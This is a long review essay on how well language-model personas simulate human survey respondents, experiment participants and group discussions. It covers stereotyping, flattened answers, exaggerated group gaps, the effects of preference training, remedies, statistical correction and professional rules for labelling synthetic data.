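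Simulated psychology experiments show a similar divide between overall effects and group differences. Hoq and Weninger cite replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in dozens of experiments, but only 46–63% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect whose size depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people more than old ones. GPT-4's effects were often larger than those in people, and it produced some where the original studies had found none.

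The optimistic and pessimistic studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A model can estimate how many people hold an opinion, and sometimes whether a message will change it, but still be wrong about who holds it. Ratto's finding that group answers can be worse than using no group information, even in leading models, is harder to reconcile with the good results.

### Respondents who answer alone

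Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated people who answer questions alone. Cheng and colleagues scored single replies, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* leaves conversations between agents to future work. Bian and colleagues compared simulated chats with human ones, but they compared whole conversations, not the speakers' groups.

Conversation could make the errors better or worse. Suppose that all the simulated people in the worked example discuss the council together, and each moves halfway towards the overall average of 3. The group averages become 2.75 and 3.25, and the standard deviation falls to 0.2. The exaggeration has halved, but everyone is more alike. Variance explained is still 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.2²) ≈ 61%, because the gap between the groups and the spread within them have shrunk by the same factor.

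If the groups talk separately instead, and each person moves halfway towards their own group's average, the gap between groups stays the same while the standard deviation within each group again falls to 0.2. Variance explained then rises to 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 86%. Real people might also move closer to those they talk to, so a simulated discussion should be compared with a human discussion among the same mix of groups, with everyone's opinion recorded before and after.

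## Where the stereotypes come from and what reduces them

Stereotypes can enter a simulation through the text a model learned from, its later training or the prompt. Only the prompt is easy to change. Few researchers can retrain a leading model on different text, so most evidence about training comes from examining the data or comparing open models before and after one stage of training.

### Jobs and groups in the training text

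Books mention professionals far more often than other workers. Bian and colleagues searched Google's collection of digitised books for the example job titles in the international classification of occupations. Professional titles made up 52.2% of the mentions and managerial titles 13.6%, while farm and elementary occupations together made up 1.7%. The characters that models invented resemble the books more than the world's workforce, especially in how few of them clean, farm or do manual labour.

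This fits the idea that what people write about determines the kinds of characters models produce, but it doesn't test that idea. Books are only part of the training data, and nobody trained a model on a different mix to see whether the characters changed. The count also depends on which job titles the classification lists, because a worker in a novel counts only if the author used one of those titles.

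Training text can also lead models to misrepresent how a group's members talk. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that their models portrayed groups as outsiders would, and they link this to the fact that text rarely records who wrote it. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well be sighted, so the model learns to continue the phrase as an outsider would. If this is right, an author's name should work better than a label, because it normally accompanies the author's own writing. The researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four groups. In all four models, this usually moved the answers of Black personas closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names made less difference for white personas.

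Lutz and colleagues found a similar benefit in survey answers. Names and mock interviews brought the models' answers to 100 Pew Research Center questions closer to those of the real groups, and reduced the differences in how well the models simulated each group. But a name can't show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, and personas with those identities were among those that sounded most like outsiders.

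### Why the answers vary too little

Wang and colleagues also attribute flattening to how models learn. The first stage of training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. They argue that this favours the most likely answer over the range of answers people give.

The formula doesn't support that argument as it stands. If p is the real share of each answer and q is the probability the model gives it, the average loss is

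−Σ p ln q, summed over all answers.

A model's average loss is lowest when it reproduces the real split of answers in a group's texts. If 70% of the texts say yes and 30% say no, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. At 90% the loss rises to 0.76, and at 100% it is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to an answer that people do give.

The flattening must therefore have some other source. The text may be repetitive, if people who write about a group keep returning to the same few themes. Later training may also narrow the answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites evidence that preference training reduces the variety of a model's output, and an argument that the standard method can only aim at a single peak in the distribution of answers.

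Wang and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 varied especially little, typically covering only three of five answer categories in 100 replies. The researchers attributed this to preference training, but a version of Llama trained on data without moralising replies also gave less varied answers than people did.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At a setting of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. On the three other measures, it still varied less than the human participants. A higher temperature spreads probability over every possible next word, including absurd ones, so it does little to recover the missing opinions.

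Researchers who want a wide range of replies rather than a portrait of a group may not need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues tried personas based on personality types, star signs and short invented biographies, such as one of a person with a cat named George. In every model, one of these alternatives produced at least as wide a range of replies as labels for race, gender, age or disability did. The alternatives also avoided the greetings GPT-4 wrote for demographic personas, such as "Hey sis" for a Black woman and "Hey buddy" for a white man.

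### Before and after preference training

Preference training could explain why simulated people are so agreeable. Bian and colleagues split PRISM and UltraFeedback, two large collections of rated replies, each at the midpoint of its rating scale. The higher-rated replies were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt. Training on such ratings would push a model towards cheerful replies that stay on the subject.

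Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and there are other reasons for caution. A reply that ignores the question usually deserves a low rating, so the link between similarity and ratings doesn't necessarily mean that raters prefer repetition. The ratings in UltraFeedback come from AI systems, and the study doesn't establish that any of its eight models was trained on either collection.

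A more direct test is to compare a base model with the assistant that a company made from it. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to people's responses. Assistants gave these responses less probability than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, on a scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

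The effect has grown, however. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Binz and colleagues found that the assistants' top choice matched people's responses less often than before. Excessive certainty therefore can't be the whole explanation, because becoming too sure of the same answers would not change the top choice.

In the psychology experiments, reasoning training moved models slightly further from human behaviour. This fits poorly with Bian and colleagues' finding that their two reasoning models had a more human tone in chats.

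The effect of later training also depends on the situation. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their assistant versions on 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing simple games over several rounds. They took the probability that the model gave to accepting or cooperating in each decision and correlated it with what the person did. Base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-round games the result reversed, and assistants were the better predictors about four times as often as base models. In the longer games, assistants also predicted better in the first round, but base models overtook them as the game went on.

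Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward fair and cooperative behaviour. People behave roughly this way before they have interacted, but after a few rounds they bluff and retaliate. This is a problem for multi-agent chats, where each message depends on the earlier ones. Telling the model to act as a selfish or an emotional player did not remove the base models' advantage in bargaining and negotiation, but the number of wins doesn't show how large the differences were.

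Both studies are good evidence that later training makes models less like people, but neither measured stereotypes, so they aren't good evidence that it makes models more prejudiced. Some errors clearly exist before that training. The base model in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* already overestimated women's share of most occupations, so preference training can't be the only reason for a surplus of women.

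### Rank, training stage and model size

Vijjini and colleagues tested whether preference training affects how agents respond to rank. They compared two versions each of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B, one trained on example replies and the other also trained with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. With preference training, bosses' advantage over subordinates in persuasion rose from 3.4 to 3.8 percentage points in Mistral and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo. The gap in compliance with unsafe requests fell from 3.6 to 3.4 points in Mistral and from 1.4 to 0.6 in OLMo. None of these changes was statistically significant.

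Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the effects of rank on persuasion and compliance arise mainly from the first stage of training and from the conversation itself. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion, by suggesting that preference training is not the main cause in these two models. The earlier versions had already been trained as assistants on example replies, which could have taught them to defer. Testing the raw base models would show whether the effect was there before that training.

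Model size seemed to matter more. The table shows the gap between bosses and subordinates, in percentage points, for a small and a large model from each of three families.

| Models | Persuasion gap, small | Persuasion gap, large | Compliance gap, small | Compliance gap, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
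| Mistral (7B and 24B) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

The findings that size matters and preference training doesn't are compatible. Preference training adjusts a model without making it larger, and it relies on ratings of replies to users. Few of those replies are likely to involve a teacher arguing with a principal, so the ratings probably do little to change how the model treats rank. A larger model may follow an argument better and so depend less on the speaker's title. It may also refuse unsafe requests more reliably, whoever makes them, which would lower both rates and shrink the gap between them.

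However, the size effect may not hold in every model family. In Vijjini and colleagues' breakdown by turn, the large Llama model's persuasion gap is above 5 points, almost as large as the small model's. In their main results, the large model's compliance gap is 2.1 points, no smaller than the small model's. Mistral's persuasion gap changed little.

Larger models are not reliably better at portraying groups. In Lutz and colleagues' tests of five models, the smallest, OLMo-2-7B, did best, ahead of a version of Llama ten times its size.

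### Telling an agent to ignore rank

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to be biased. Vijjini and colleagues defined authority bias in the prompt and told agents to aim for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. The table compares persuasion rates without this instruction and with the instruction to aim for none. The ratio is the boss's rate divided by the subordinate's.

| Model and instruction | Subordinate persuades boss | Boss persuades subordinate | Ratio |
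|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 20.5% | 26.6% | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no bias | 15.8% | 20.7% | 1.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 25.0% | 30.9% | 1.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no bias | 19.4% | 23.8% | 1.23 |
| GPT-5, none | 15.7% | 18.2% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5, no bias | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.13 |

Vijjini and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the most controllable model because its gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.2. But the instruction removed nearly all persuasion, and two rates close to zero can't differ by much. The boss's relative advantage hardly changed in any of the three models, though GPT-5's rates were so low that a handful of conversations could shift its ratio.

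The cause may be the prompt's wording, which defined the bias as giving more weight to people of higher status. An agent can avoid that by giving no weight to anyone. Asking GPT-5 for a low degree of bias produced rates of 5.4% and 6.9%, a larger relative advantage for bosses than with no instruction. Asking for a high degree left the rates almost unchanged. The model evidently became harder or easier to persuade in general, without adjusting how much rank mattered.

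Compliance with unsafe requests fell in the same way, from 5.2% and 7.4% to 0.2% and 0.3%. This is a success for a safety team, whatever happens to the ratio, but making staff impossible to persuade adds a new error to a simulation of a school. Telling agents to judge each argument on its merits might work better, but a fair test would have to check that agents of equal rank still persuade each other as often as before.

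Changing how the model represents rank internally might allow finer control than adding a sentence to the prompt. Vijjini and colleagues leave open whether anyone can separate the effects of rank from a model's other representations.

### When every detail becomes an instruction

A persona can cause exaggeration even when every statement in it is true. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) simulated a network like Twitter with 500 agents, each with a persona based on a respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas included political statements such as "You are a strong Democrat". They also listed anything the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100 as something the person loved, and anything rated 10 or less as something the person hated.

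Before any interaction, the agents rated both parties, and the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. The researchers then removed the love and hate lists, the party label and the past vote, one after another. The agents kept their general ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and their views on which problems mattered most.

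Removing the lists reduced the gap in party ratings to the real value, but judgements of character softened only when the party label was removed too. With full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party. Removing both the lists and the party label increased cross-party follows the most.

Michailidis and colleagues summarised segregation with the E–I index,

(links between parties − links within parties) / all links,

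which is −1 when nobody follows the other side. In a real Twitter network of US state legislators, 21.5% of the links crossed party lines, which corresponds to an index of about −0.57. Republican agents came close to that share without the lists and the party label. Democratic agents reached it only when the past vote was gone as well, and by then the gap in party ratings had become too small. No version of the persona matched all the human figures, and legislators are a poor stand-in for ordinary users anyway. The experiment is better evidence that a few sentences can decide the outcome than that any particular set of sentences is correct.

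Each agent also had a short public biography, which other agents saw before deciding whether to follow that agent. Deleting the political statements from these biographies alone made little difference to the segregation. The segregation therefore came mainly from the identity assigned in each agent's own prompt, and much less from what the agent could see about the others.

The researchers think the problem is that a survey records a person's opinion but not how much it matters to them. Someone may detest the National Rifle Association but rarely think about it, while an agent prompted with "You hate the NRA" is given that statement every time it chooses a post. Adding ordinary detail did not reduce political segregation, which stayed the same when half the agents loved soccer and the other half hated it. Agents also began to divide over soccer as the political statements disappeared, though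 never as sharply as they had over politics.

### How much personal detail helps

If labels encourage stereotypes, a fuller description of a real person might reduce them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* tested this with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each digital twin was a language model prompted with a real person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. The researchers scored each twin's answer as 1 minus its distance from the person's answer, measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

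*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o to simulate the same 1,052 Americans. An AI had interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The table shows the share of General Social Survey questions on which the simulation chose the person's exact answer, next to the results for the twins.

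| Information in the prompt | Exact matches (Park and colleagues) | Closeness (twins) | Correlation (twins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | – | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | – | – |
| Answers to other questions | 69.3% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | – | – |
| Answers and interview | 72.8% | – | – |

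For the twins, 500 answers added almost nothing to closeness, where even random answers scored 0.629. The correlation improved more, so the extra detail helped to rank people but made the answers barely more accurate. Suppose that two similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both, and full personas might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are wrong by one point each time, but only the full personas put the two people in the right order.

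The twins also remained stereotyped. Their answers were closer to those of personas given only demographics (an average difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem, and the highest correlation for any version was 0.232.

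By contrast, detail clearly improved accuracy in Park and colleagues' study. People who retook the survey after two weeks gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, and combining interviews with survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographic personas and that benchmark. Giving everyone the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so demographics and self-written paragraphs had added hardly anything.

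Stereotyping fell too. Park and colleagues checked whether a simulation agreed more with the real person or with a simulation based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations using self-written personas agreed more with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 percentage points, while the combined version agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. The combined version also exaggerated the link between attitudes and ideology less than demographic personas did. The average correlation was 0.26 in real people, 0.57 with demographic personas and 0.38 with the combined version. Answers were less flattened as well, with their spread rising from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

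The two studies most likely disagree because the personal information was more relevant to the questions in Park and colleagues' study. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but estimate that participants still stated the answers to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews, and that another four in ten could be inferred. Answers to one part of a social survey also predict answers to the rest well. The twins were tested on new studies, often on subjects that their 500 answers did not cover. The models differed too, but this is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because changing the model did little to improve the twins.

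Results on behaviour support this reading. Park and colleagues found that interview and survey data did not reduce their simulations' errors in economic games with real money. Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire scores to their experiment transcripts, and found effects between −0.02 and 0.02 on how well models predicted individual responses. Including participants' ages did not improve predictions even in studies of how behaviour changes with age.

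The content of an interview seems to matter more than its wording. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript reduced it to 67.1%, still well above the accuracy with self-written paragraphs. Having a person write the persona is therefore not enough if the text contains little that is relevant to the questions.

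Detail also made the simulations fairer in some respects. The accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, although the gap by religious attendance rose from 2.7 to 3.9. Detail still matters with newer models. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 compressed the range of answers more than the older GPT-4o did.

### Training on human answers

Wang and colleagues limit their argument about outsiders to models trained on ordinary online text, so it doesn't cover models trained on data that links each text to a known author. Surveys and experiments provide such a link, and several groups have used them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

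*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) addresses flattening by training models to predict how each subgroup's answers divide between the options, instead of one answer per person. This reduced the distance between simulated and real distributions by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives, and it helped both small and large subgroups. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) used a similar method with countries. Seven models improved even on countries and questions missing from their training. But the simulated countries still differed from each other less than the real ones do, and the errors were largest on new questions.

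Park and colleagues separated the benefits of fine-tuning and personal detail. Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, matched 69.0% of people's answers when its prompt contained their interviews and survey answers. Training it on other participants' data raised this to 75.2%, the best result in the study. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so learning how people generally answer evidently does not make up for a lack of detail about the person being simulated.

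The model reached 75.2% only after learning from other people's answers to the test questions, and no such answers exist for a new question. A conventional statistical program given the same answers reached 72.6%. Fine-tuning also failed to make the economic games realistic, because the model made the same choice for nearly everyone.

Some of the benefit can carry over to new tasks. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama that researchers had trained on an earlier collection of psychology experiments. This training improved Centaur's predictions of people in experiments outside its training data, with an average effect of 0.28. That is about twice the size of the loss caused by ordinary assistant training, so further training doesn't have to make a model less human. Yet *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports that twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1,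 possibly because the underlying Llama model was weaker or the format was unfamiliar.

These models were trained on the answers people gave or the choices they made in experiments. Training agents to hold a realistic conversation would require transcripts of group discussions labelled with the speakers' identities, and none of these studies used such transcripts.

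## When simulated people can stand in for human participants

A simulated person that is good enough to help a survey designer find confusing questions can still mislead a campaign deciding which voters to address. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate synthetic respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They worry least about using them to test a questionnaire, more about using them to fill gaps in human data, and most about using them to replace human respondents altogether.

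### Piloting a questionnaire

Before sending out a survey, researchers can have agents complete it many times to find ambiguous wording, broken links between questions and combinations of answers that leave a respondent unable to continue. It hardly matters whether the agents answer as real people would, because a broken link is a fault regardless of who finds it.

Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, extended this idea to the meaning of questions. Their tool creates 50 personas and collects the model's reasoning before each answer. One draft question asked how often people had encountered online content that AI had created or altered. Personas who knew little about AI chose "rarely" because they doubted they would notice it, and those who knew more chose "often" because they thought they would. The question confused exposure to AI content with the ability to recognise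 it, which is a real flaw even if the personas are stereotypes.

Twelve researchers tried the tool on their own studies and found it useful. Its criticisms often matched problems the researchers had found separately in human pilots or interviews, even when it was doubtful that the simulated answers were accurate. The main danger is flattening, because agents that all read a question the same way will not show that it can be read another way. Agents also don't skim or get bored as people do. A simulated pilot that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that people will understand the questions.

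### Generating hypotheses

Researchers can also simulate many possible experiments and run only the most promising ones with people. Hullman and colleagues call this simulate-then-validate. A wrong prediction wastes one study, and the human experiment corrects it.

The relevant distortion is that simulated participants tend to show effects whether or not people do. Hullman and colleagues note that in the replications where models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are correct. At those rates, about 8 correct ideas and 75 wrong ones would pass the simulated test, leaving the share of correct ideas at about 10%. This is close to a worst case, since both rates are the highest reported and a non-significant result in people doesn't prove that there is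 no effect.

Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than a pass mark. In the headline experiment by Hoq and Weninger, the accuracy label's effects on human and GPT-5.2 ratings correlated at 0.86 across 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The correlation was 0.72 even for the small Llama model, which exaggerated the effects. Much of this pattern is easy to predict, though, because an "accurate" label should raise a rating and an "inaccurate" one should lower it. In another set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, but both errors concerned small effects, which are common in social science.

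### Estimating an average

Simulations do best at predicting averages, mostly on familiar questions about American politics. They did much worse on Korean policy questions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 Korean personas with two national surveys on eight questions, each reduced to a choice between two positions. The table shows the share choosing the first position on some of these questions, with the personas simulated by GPT-6 Sol.

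| Topic | Real respondents | Full personas | Demographics only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and family | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Economic support for families | 56% | 11% | 15% | 0% |
| Climate technology | 51% | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Means of protecting the environment | 54% | 43% | 38% | 18% |
| Average error, all eight questions | – | 31 points | 30 points | 41 points |

Personas helped, but a full life story helped no more than four demographic facts. The other five models made similar errors. Forcing a choice between two positions might have made the answers more extreme, but the mismatch remained when the researchers used the original questionnaires.

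A company can easily repeat a simulation to see whether the result is stable, but stability is weak evidence of accuracy. *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a test of this by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran the same 123-variable survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three successive weeks, with new human samples and with 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

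When the researchers asked a model to generate a whole batch of respondents at once, the results passed 59% of the checks for consistency between weeks. Generating the respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, reached 86%, almost the same as the human samples' 87%. The better methods mostly improved the simulations' internal consistency, while average agreement with the human answers stayed below 50% in nearly all conditions.

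### Comparing groups

Exaggeration matters most when somebody acts on a difference between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* examines a common commercial decision: which segment of the population to target. For each survey question and each trait, such as education, the researchers found the segment with the largest share of answers at the high end of the scale and measured the gap between it and the segment with the smallest share. They then compared the simulated results with the real surveys.

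The models typically made the gaps two to four times as large as the real ones. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The model picked the wrong segment in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international cases, it showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 or less. For two of the other models, this figure reached 41%.

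Part of the inflation would occur even with a perfect simulation, because the real shares come from the full surveys while the simulated ones come from only about 100 respondents per question. If those 100 were spread evenly over seven political categories, each would have about 14 people. Even if exactly half of the population in every category agreed with a statement, the highest and lowest categories in such a sample would differ by about 36 percentage points on average by chance alone.

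The largest errors are too big to be due to chance. Real education groups differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points (95% interval 60 to 86).

The figures for wrong segments should also be compared with random choice, which is wrong half the time between men and women and six times out of seven among seven categories. A wrong choice also matters little if the real segments barely differ. Even so, a company that acted on these simulations would often address the wrong people and overestimate the benefit.

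Jang and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to small samples. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6 Sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. When the real difference exceeded 5 points, the personas reversed it more often than they matched it.

### Predicting an individual

How well a simulation predicts an individual's answers depends on how much the researcher already knows about that person. A persona with only demographics does no better than a table of typical answers, while adding long interviews and survey answers, as Park and colleagues did, improved predictions considerably. This supports limited uses, such as estimating how a well-documented respondent would have answered a question they skipped.

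Rothschild and colleagues compare using a language model to fill in missing answers with imputation, the standard statistical method for estimating them, but warn that nobody can inspect how the model arrives at its estimate. The risk grows when the data include few or no people from a group. A sensible check is to hide some answers that people gave, have the model fill them in, and compare its errors with those of ordinary imputation. This check works only if the people who skip a question resemble those who answer it.

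### Studying how a group interacts

For group discussions, it matters whether agents change one another's minds. Jang and colleagues had groups of six agents, split evenly on a policy question, debate for three rounds. They asked each agent privately for its opinion before the debate and after every round. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and most groups ended with a clear majority.

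The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier messages. In five of the six models, the rooms reached nearly the same final positions as in the original debates. When the agents answered the question again without writing anything, the rooms stayed close to an even split. Writing out their own arguments therefore seems to have changed the agents' answers more than reading other agents' arguments did. Other agents' messages accounted for a change of only about 0.3 agents per room, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas beforehand.

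Adding a single line that reminded agents of their starting position made them much less likely to change sides. Whether agents had changed sides could not be judged from the quality of the transcript, since rooms in which nobody did scored at least as high on respect, reasoning and responsiveness as rooms in which some did.

People may also change their minds when they write down arguments on their own, and the study had no human group that did this. But it did compare agents with a real deliberation, a 2017 citizens' panel on two South Korean nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built the agents from the survey records of 498 respondents. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

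*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), a smaller experiment, found the opposite problem. It gave 12 agents the characters from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The agents failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, while Llama 4 Scout's changed between two and six, depending on the prompt.

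Ersoz attributes the difference to heavier preference training in GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each condition had only three runs. The personas probably contributed to the deadlock, because they listed each juror's biases and arguments, and usually the initial vote. A similar reminder kept Jang and colleagues' agents from changing sides. A researcher can apparently make a group flexible or stubborn by changing a few lines of the prompt.

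Simulated debates may still be useful for collecting arguments. Jang and colleagues' agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over three rounds, and most gave reasons for both sides. A policymaker could use a list of these reasons to prepare a real discussion without assuming that the agents represent anybody.

### The case for a cheap instrument

Supporters of simulation can point out that the alternative is often no study at all. A small charity may be unable to afford a survey, and a researcher with 40 possible messages can't test them all on people. An imperfect prediction that costs a few dollars could still help them choose better. There is also some optimism in legal scholarship, where *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises the possibility of "generative juries", citing research that found human-like dynamics in groups of agents.

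Investors are optimistic too. In February 2026, Simile raised $100 million to build systems that predict human behaviour, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

Rothschild and colleagues answer much of the argument from cost. Online panels of real people are already fairly cheap, so simulation saves the most money on people who are hard to reach, who are probably also the people models simulate worst. An imperfect prediction can also be worse than none if it leads somebody to act on a difference that doesn't exist. The argument is therefore convincing for pilots and early ideas, where people will later correct the mistakes, but much less so for a final decision.

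### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Others accept simulated answers as evidence only alongside answers from a human sample. Hullman and colleagues argue for this in the most detail, by contrasting informal checks with statistical correction.

Researchers using what they call a heuristic approach show informally that a model resembles people in one setting and then rely on it in a related one. They might show that it reproduces the direction of known effects, that its predictions are accurate, or that readers can't tell its answers from human ones. They use the simulated answers from the related setting without adjusting them.

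For this to be valid, two conditions must hold. The first is that the model must not have learned the test material in training, since recall of a known study would make it look better than it is. The second is that its errors must not distort the quantity under study. Suppose that 50% of both Democrats and Republicans support a policy, and a model predicts 45% and 55%. Its average error is zero, but it has invented a difference of 10 points. In general, the error in the estimated difference between two groups is

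average error for group 1 − average error for group 2.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a small error in the resulting estimates. In a statistical demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could confirm the second condition only by comparing the model's answers with human ones, and having those answers would largely remove the need for the simulation.

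Statistical correction measures the error instead of assuming that it is harmless. A method called prediction-powered inference has the model predict the answers of real participants and of many other people from the same population. For an average, the formula is

corrected estimate = H − λ(S₁ − S₂),

where H is the average human answer, S₁ is the average prediction for the same people and S₂ is the average prediction for the others.

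Suppose a town asks 200 residents whether the library should close on Sundays, and 52% say yes. A model predicts 60% for these residents and 63% for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 63) = 55%. The model's prediction is 8 points too high for the 200 residents, but this bias should raise both predictions equally, so it cancels out. The estimate is 3 points above the survey result because the model predicts that these 200 residents are 3 points less favourable to closing than the town as a whole.

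The factor λ determines how much weight the predictions get. Researchers set it to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it falls towards zero if the predictions are useless. The estimate then relies on the human answers alone.

A related method starts from the simulated average and subtracts the error measured in the human sample. In the example, this gives 63 − (60 − 52) = 55%, the same result. Another method models how the error varies with people's characteristics and corrects each prediction separately.

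The best reply to this position is that the benefit is small. If ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the real answers, n human participants combined with an unlimited number of simulated ones are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human participants when estimating an average. A correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins with full personas achieved, would make 1,000 participants worth 1,042. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth 1,333.

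Actual results have been similarly modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. In another, which used 100 human answers to two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to measure the error would be just as happy using those alone.

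The correction also requires that the participants and the simulated people come from the same population, or that the researchers reweight them to match. It can't make up for a group that is missing from the human sample. Still, a modest gain in precision could be worthwhile in an expensive health study, and the correction is the only approach here that protects the result from a badly biased model.

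### Objections that accuracy doesn't answer

Some critics would object to replacing participants even if the simulated answers matched real ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that replacement continues a history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. They cite research that used blindfolded sighted people in place of blind participants. Another example is autism, where relatives and carers have sometimes argued for medical treatment while autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. On this view, being asked has a value of its own, and members of a group should have authority over how others describe their experience.

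Consent raises a separate problem. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) recognises people's right to withdraw from a study or decline any question. A digital twin could answer a question that the person it copies would have refused. A purely demographic persona copies no individual, so a researcher has nobody to ask for permission, but it still produces opinions in the name of a group that never agreed to this.

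A supporter could reply that people can consent to a simulated twin and limit its use, that human studies also leave groups out, and that a simulation might at least alert researchers to a problem they had overlooked. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept some of this and do not reject every use of simulation. They consider it more defensible when it supplements human participants (as in a pilot), when a study would otherwise be unaffordable, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

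The objection is strongest when the answers help decide how a group will be treated; much less is at stake when a company tests the scent of a soap. If a council simulates disabled residents instead of consulting them, those residents lose a chance to reject the council's options, however accurate the simulation is. The research company Verian makes a related argument that real voices remain essential for democratic legitimacy.

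### Current professional rules

Professional bodies have so far concentrated on honest labelling. AAPOR's members amended its code in June 2026 to state that participants are human beings and that AI-generated responses are not participants. Under the new code, researchers should not describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey". They must identify any simulated cases, explain how they generated them, report the number of human responses and disclose how people checked the AI's work. AAPOR has also replaced its five-year review of the code with more frequent reviews because AI is changing quickly, according to its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026).

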